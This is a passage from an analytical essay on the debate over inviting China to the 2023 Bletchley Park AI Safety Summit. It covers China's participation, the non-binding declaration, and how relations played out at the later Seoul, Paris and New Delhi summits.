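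Air Street, a London investment firm that backs AI companies, made a more practical objection. Air Street Press' *China has no place at the UK AI Safety Summit* argued that democracies had not yet agreed among themselves on many of the issues, and had little to gain from including a hostile government with a record of subverting international institutions. Air Street also thought the calls to include China showed how unserious the proposals for global AI governance were.

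Air Street's best point is about timing, and Japan had made a similar case to Britain that summer. A government that wants to weaken an agreement can do so more easily while the other parties are still divided. Garfinkel and Heim had described the opposite risk, that China would reject rules written without it. Which risk is greater depends on what the meeting is for. If Britain had wanted binding rules in November 2023, Air Street would have had the stronger argument. When the aim is a first statement about the dangers, a hostile government has less to subvert and learns little that it could not read in published research.

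The best-known attack came from Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, in a letter she made public on 26 October, six days before the summit. City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* quotes the letter at length. Truss said she was "deeply disturbed" that Britain would welcome representatives of a state that had used technology to oppress millions. She argued that Beijing saw AI "as a means of state control and a tool for national security", a fundamentally different attitude from the West's. She said that Dowden's decision in 2020, as digital secretary, to remove Huawei's equipment from Britain's 5G networks should have guided the choice of guests. She asked Sunak to reconsider, arguing that "no reasonable person" would expect China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit, given its attitude to international law.

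The Huawei comparison, which the Labour MP Neil Coyle had also made in August, is the weakest part of the letter because a ban on Chinese equipment does not rule out talks. Dowden, who had taken the Huawei decision she praised, was by now one of the invitation's main defenders and evidently saw no contradiction.

Truss's point about state control was stronger. Clifford, who supported the invitation, told MPs that China's AI rules were much stricter than anything in the West, and that one obvious reason was that a state without free speech has to control its models more tightly. But a government can want AI for censorship and also fear that someone will use it to build a biological weapon. Clifford said that when he visited the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, its staff talked about AI systems that copy themselves and about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, much as western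 safety researchers do. His interviewer suggested that they had simply picked up these concerns from the West, and Clifford did not know how far that was true. The views of researchers at one institute also may not reflect those of the Communist Party.

Her prediction that China would not comply is the most serious objection. The government never claimed to have a way of making China keep its word. But the summit was set to produce a non-binding statement, so Britain would not be giving anything up in exchange for a Chinese promise. If China ignored the statement, Britain would be in roughly the same position as before, apart from the embarrassment and whatever prestige the invitation had given Beijing.

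Sunak defended the invitation in a speech on AI the same morning. Truss's letter became public only afterwards, so he was answering his critics in general. He said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without "at least trying" to engage all the leading AI powers, and that inviting China might not have been easy but was right. Britain would have met the low standard of "at least trying" even if nobody had come from Beijing, so his claim is hard to refute. Sunak did not say what he would do if China attended and signed but did not change its behaviour.

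Bob Seely, a Conservative member of the Foreign Affairs Committee who also wanted a tougher China policy, disagreed with Truss. He told The Independent that the invitation was "broadly good news". He saw a risk that China would find out what everyone else was doing "and then do their own thing", and he feared that dictators would use AI to identify dissent before it happened. But he thought it wrong to shut China out before the conversation had started.

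### China's answer

Beijing's first public reaction was to complain about the terms on which China might attend. On 17 September, two days before Cleverly's announcement, China Daily's *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023) described his August visit as an effort to repair relations and said "anti-China forces" in London had since undone that effort. The newspaper called it "probably no coincidence" that British police had arrested the researcher just before Sunak met Li, but the arrest was in March and only the news of it was recent. It blamed American objections for the suggestion that China might attend "in some capacity", and called it ludicrous for a leading AI country to wait on the sidelines while like-minded countries took the decisions. It told Sunak to "show some backbone" and invite China as a full participant.

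In private the Chinese were easier to deal with. Clifford went to Beijing with other members of the summit team, and they found they were "pushing on an open door", which none of them had expected to the same degree. China was keen to send academics and some companies as well as officials. He thought the timing had helped. China felt far behind in AI in late 2023, partly because American export controls on chips seemed to be working, and so had a reason to take part. By the time of the interview, some months later, Chinese confidence had recovered, and he was unsure China would have agreed to as much if the summit had been held the following May. This explanation does not rely on Cleverly's visit, although the visit may have helped Clifford's team get a hearing.

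China took more than a month to give a public answer. On 19 September its embassy in London could not immediately say whether anyone would attend, according to VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*. On the morning of 26 October Dowden told BBC radio that China had accepted but added, "we'll wait to see everyone who actually turns up", as LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023) reported. Later that day Sunak said he could not be sure "with 100 per cent certainty" that China would be there.

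There was some reason to doubt that China would attend. The United States had just tightened its controls on selling advanced AI chips to China, and Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) suggested that Beijing was leaving itself room to withdraw at the last minute. The day after the American move, Xi had launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for countries to work together on AI and opposed technological barriers. This gave China another way to promote its views if it stayed away from Bletchley.

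On 30 October two sources told Reuters that China would send Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology. In *China to send tech vice minister to global AI summit in Britain*, Chen and Goh (2023) described the acceptance as another sign of a thaw after Cleverly's trip, but offered no evidence that the trip had caused it. On the evening of 31 October, the day before the summit opened, China had still not said publicly whom it was sending.

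## China at Bletchley Park: the declaration, the second day and later summits

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke in the opening session at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023. Michelle Donelan, the UK science secretary, opened the summit, and the government's programme then set aside time for comments by "nations at the frontier of AI development". Wu shared the platform with Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, whose department had tightened controls on chip sales to China two weeks earlier.

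### Wu's speech

Raimondo said that countries competing vigorously still had to "search for global solutions to global problems", according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023). Wu was conciliatory too. He offered more dialogue on AI safety and said China would contribute to an international system for governing AI in which all countries could take part, as Coulter, Sandle and James reported for Reuters. He also said that humans must control AI, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023).

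Parts of the speech were more pointed. Wu said that countries of every size had "equal rights to develop and use AI", and he wanted AI technology to be open-source, so that anyone could use and adapt it. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Time that he took the remark about rights as an allusion to the American chip controls. He added that China benefits from the open release of AI models, while some people in the West were turning against it for fear of misuse (Henshall and Gordon, 2023, *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*).

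The Chinese delegation also promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi had launched on 18 October. The delegation asked for developing countries to have more say in governing AI and planned separate talks with other governments, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023). China's ambassador had made a similar case at the UN Security Council in July, so China had not, in order to attend, changed its view of who should write the rules. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) briefly mentions the initiative in a list with a South Korean proposal and an African Union strategy.

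### The text of the declaration

Gale and Xing (2023) reported in the China Daily article *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* that the governments had agreed the Bletchley Declaration before the summit opened. China must therefore have settled its terms beforehand, and nothing Wu said on the day could have changed them.

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines "frontier" AI as the most capable general-purpose models and some potentially harmful specialised systems. The main dangers the governments described were deliberate misuse and loss of human control over systems that did not do what people intended. They were especially concerned about cyber security, biotechnology and disinformation. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and admitted that nobody fully understood what the models could do.

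For Britain this warning was the most valuable part of China's agreement. After Cleverly's talks in August, only the British readout had recorded any agreement between the two governments on the risks of AI, but in November China itself endorsed a stronger statement.

The governments' promises were much weaker than their warning. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, support an international research network and meet again in 2024. Each would also develop domestic policies suited to the risks, including safety tests and more government expertise. They said companies building unusually powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they planned to measure and control dangerous capabilities.

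The declaration was not binding. It contains no limits on building or using any AI system, no inspections, no penalties and no body to judge whether a government has kept its word. Its promise about domestic policy allowed approaches to differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". A government could therefore do almost nothing new and still claim to be keeping to the text. The declaration also omits military AI, surveillance and censorship, although Liz Truss had given the use of AI for state control as one of her main reasons for not inviting China.

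Much of the wording suited Beijing. The proviso about national circumstances is close to what China had asked for at the Security Council, and the passages on helping developing countries match what Wu said at the summit. The declaration mentions human rights but not democracy, which had been part of Cleverly's first principle for AI in July. Brazil, India, Kenya and others had their own reasons to want the passages on development, so it is hard to know which government asked for which words. But China does not seem to have given up much to join.

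### Twenty-eight countries or 29

Governments "signed" the declaration only in a loose sense, by agreeing to the text and appearing in the list at its end of countries represented at the summit. The published declaration has no signatures.

The list has 29 entries, but one is the European Union, so the correct count is 28 countries and the EU. According to a note under the list, "countries" can include international organisations, which may be why Henshall and Gordon counted 29 countries. China Daily reported 27 countries and the EU, one too few. Its reporters may have relied on the opening of the UK government's press release *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), which refers to 28 countries "including the US, EU and China". Further down, the release refers to 28 countries "as well as the EU". New Zealand joined in October 2024, bringing the total to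 29 countries and the EU.

### The second day

The programme for 2 November had two parallel meetings. Sunak would bring together "a small group of governments, companies and experts", while Donelan would "reconvene international counterparts to agree next steps". The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (2023) did not list China among the participants in Sunak's first session, naming instead the United States, the EU, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the UN, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video.

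Sunak's group produced an agreement on testing AI models for dangers to national security, safety and society, before and after their release. Ten countries and the EU joined it, along with ten companies or company divisions, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists all the participants, and neither China nor any Chinese company is among them. Wu was also absent from the group photograph and the official handshakes. Kinnard (2023), in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, reported for the Associated Press that China did not attend the second day.

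According to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not* (2023), the Chinese science ministry said the next day that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on the Thursday after all. It told reporters to ask the British why he had not appeared in public. A British spokesperson would not discuss individual countries.

Reuters offered several possible explanations. Dowden had said on the first day that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions of like-minded countries. Britain may have wanted to present a united front, and China had not backed the testing agreement. Wu was also junior to the other people in the photograph, who included the American vice president.

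The British and Chinese accounts are compatible if Wu went to Donelan's meeting and not to Sunak's. Donelan's meeting was for ministers, and Clifford told MPs that China was absent from the session for like-minded countries. Wu also had a reason to attend Donelan's meeting. That day the governments agreed to support an international scientific report on AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Sunak said that every country would nominate experts to advise on it. The nominations came up at a roundtable that Donelan chaired, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Cleverly, who had visited Beijing in August, chaired another of the day's roundtables with Donelan, so Wu may have attended a session that Cleverly helped run.

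The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, had a seat in Sunak's closed session, and its president wrote about the summit a week later in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023). He did not name Wu among those present. He recalled that the group discussed how best to engage countries "including China", which would have been an awkward subject with a Chinese vice minister at the table. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* does place Wu at the closed-door "government leaders' meetings", but that could be a loose description of either meeting.

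The most likely reason Britain kept quiet about Wu is political. Newspapers had reported that Chinese officials would come for the first day only, and Sunak's critics in his own party would have had a new complaint if the government had announced that they would also attend the second.

### "Both were wrong"

At the closing press conference, a journalist asked Sunak why he had excluded China from the final day. He did not answer directly, but said he had achieved what he wanted, with China engaged in the process. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) recalled that some people had told him not to invite China and others had said he would never get an agreement with it, and he said "both were wrong."

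He was right that people had wrongly predicted China would not agree. But the declaration was only a day old, so it was too early to test Truss's prediction that China would not comply. Its wording is also so loose that it would be hard to show that any government had broken it.

Many early verdicts were favourable but qualified. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, Gill (2023) said that the summit's results were near the top of what anyone could have expected two weeks earlier, and that Sunak seemed to have survived the controversy over China. But he thought Britain had little chance of leading any lasting regime that included both the United States and China. Greg Clark, who had wanted the summit open to all countries, was pleased that the Chinese had signed along with the Americans. When PoliticsHome asked him how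 the countries would work together, he said that was the next step.

The Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* was much harsher, dismissing the outcome as "a jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes". This is fair to most of the declaration's promises but less fair to its warning about catastrophic harm, since rival governments had not signed such a statement before, at least by Sunak's account.

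Cuéllar gave the strongest praise, calling the summit "nothing less than a major diplomatic achievement". He based this partly on the mistaken claim that China had signed the commitment to test models before release, but China is not on the official list for that agreement. His remaining evidence for what Britain obtained from China is the declaration and support for Bengio's report.

The experts who spoke to Henshall and Gordon disagreed about whether China and the United States could build on the declaration. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thought they could cooperate on narrow common interests without being on good terms, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Drexel doubted it. He said American diplomats had often tried to keep shared problems such as climate change and space debris separate from the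 wider rivalry, but felt that China always put the rivalry first. He also described the American chip controls as "something close to economic war". Trager's example shows that bitter rivals can agree on a common danger, but the nuclear treaty, unlike the declaration, placed binding duties on its members and came with inspections.

Drexel was also unsure what China's interest in AI safety meant. A week before the summit, several Chinese academics, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, had co-written a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel suspected that officials had approved it in advance. That could mean that Beijing shared the academics' concern, or that it saw talk of safety as a way to gain time for its own developers to catch up.

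Later evidence makes it more likely that China's concern was real. *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) pointed out that Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had both called for measures to stop people losing control of AI, and that in 2024 the Communist Party linked AI safety to national security in its long-term plans. Singer, a researcher at Carnegie, called the invitation to Bletchley "politically challenging but ultimately correct" and wrote that China's leaders now repeatedly praised the summit. It is hard to say how much of the change was due to Bletchley, because Clifford had found researchers in Beijing worrying about the same dangers before the summit.

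Singer published his article in October 2024, as David Lammy, Labour's Foreign Secretary, began a visit to China. Singer wanted Britain and China to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, agree on safety conditions for the riskiest models and fund research into ways of checking developers' safety tests. He also warned that technical exchanges could end up improving China's AI. He presented his proposals as work yet to be started, which suggests that Bletchley had not led to much direct cooperation between the two countries in its first year.

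### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Britain and China joined the same statement at only one of the next three summits. China took part in the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did not join the main texts. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 20 governments as participants. All of them except China appear in the summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which 27 countries and the EU adopted. Those countries included Britain, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, so support extended beyond close American allies.

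A smaller group of leaders had agreed the Seoul Declaration the day before. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists ten countries and the EU. The leaders' annex on safety research, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), has exactly the same members as the testing agreement from the second day at Bletchley. Sunak's small group therefore continued after his summit, still without China.

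The Seoul summit also makes China's agreement at Bletchley look more meaningful. A government could evidently attend one of these summits and decline to join its statement, so Wu's attendance did not automatically commit China to the Bletchley Declaration.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, China was one of 58 countries that signed a declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI, but Britain and the United States did not sign, The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported. Keir Starmer's spokesperson said Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest", according to Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill of Reuters. The declaration was largely about widening access to AI, avoiding concentrated markets and making the technology sustainable, which was closer to what Wu had asked for at Bletchley than to what Sunak had wanted.

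Britain, China and the United States all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026. ThePrint (2026) reported 88 endorsements from countries and international organisations. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) noted that the declaration is non-binding, and Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. Iran and Myanmar also endorsed it, according to the list published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade (2026), so agreement between Britain and China on this text is weak evidence of how close they are on AI.
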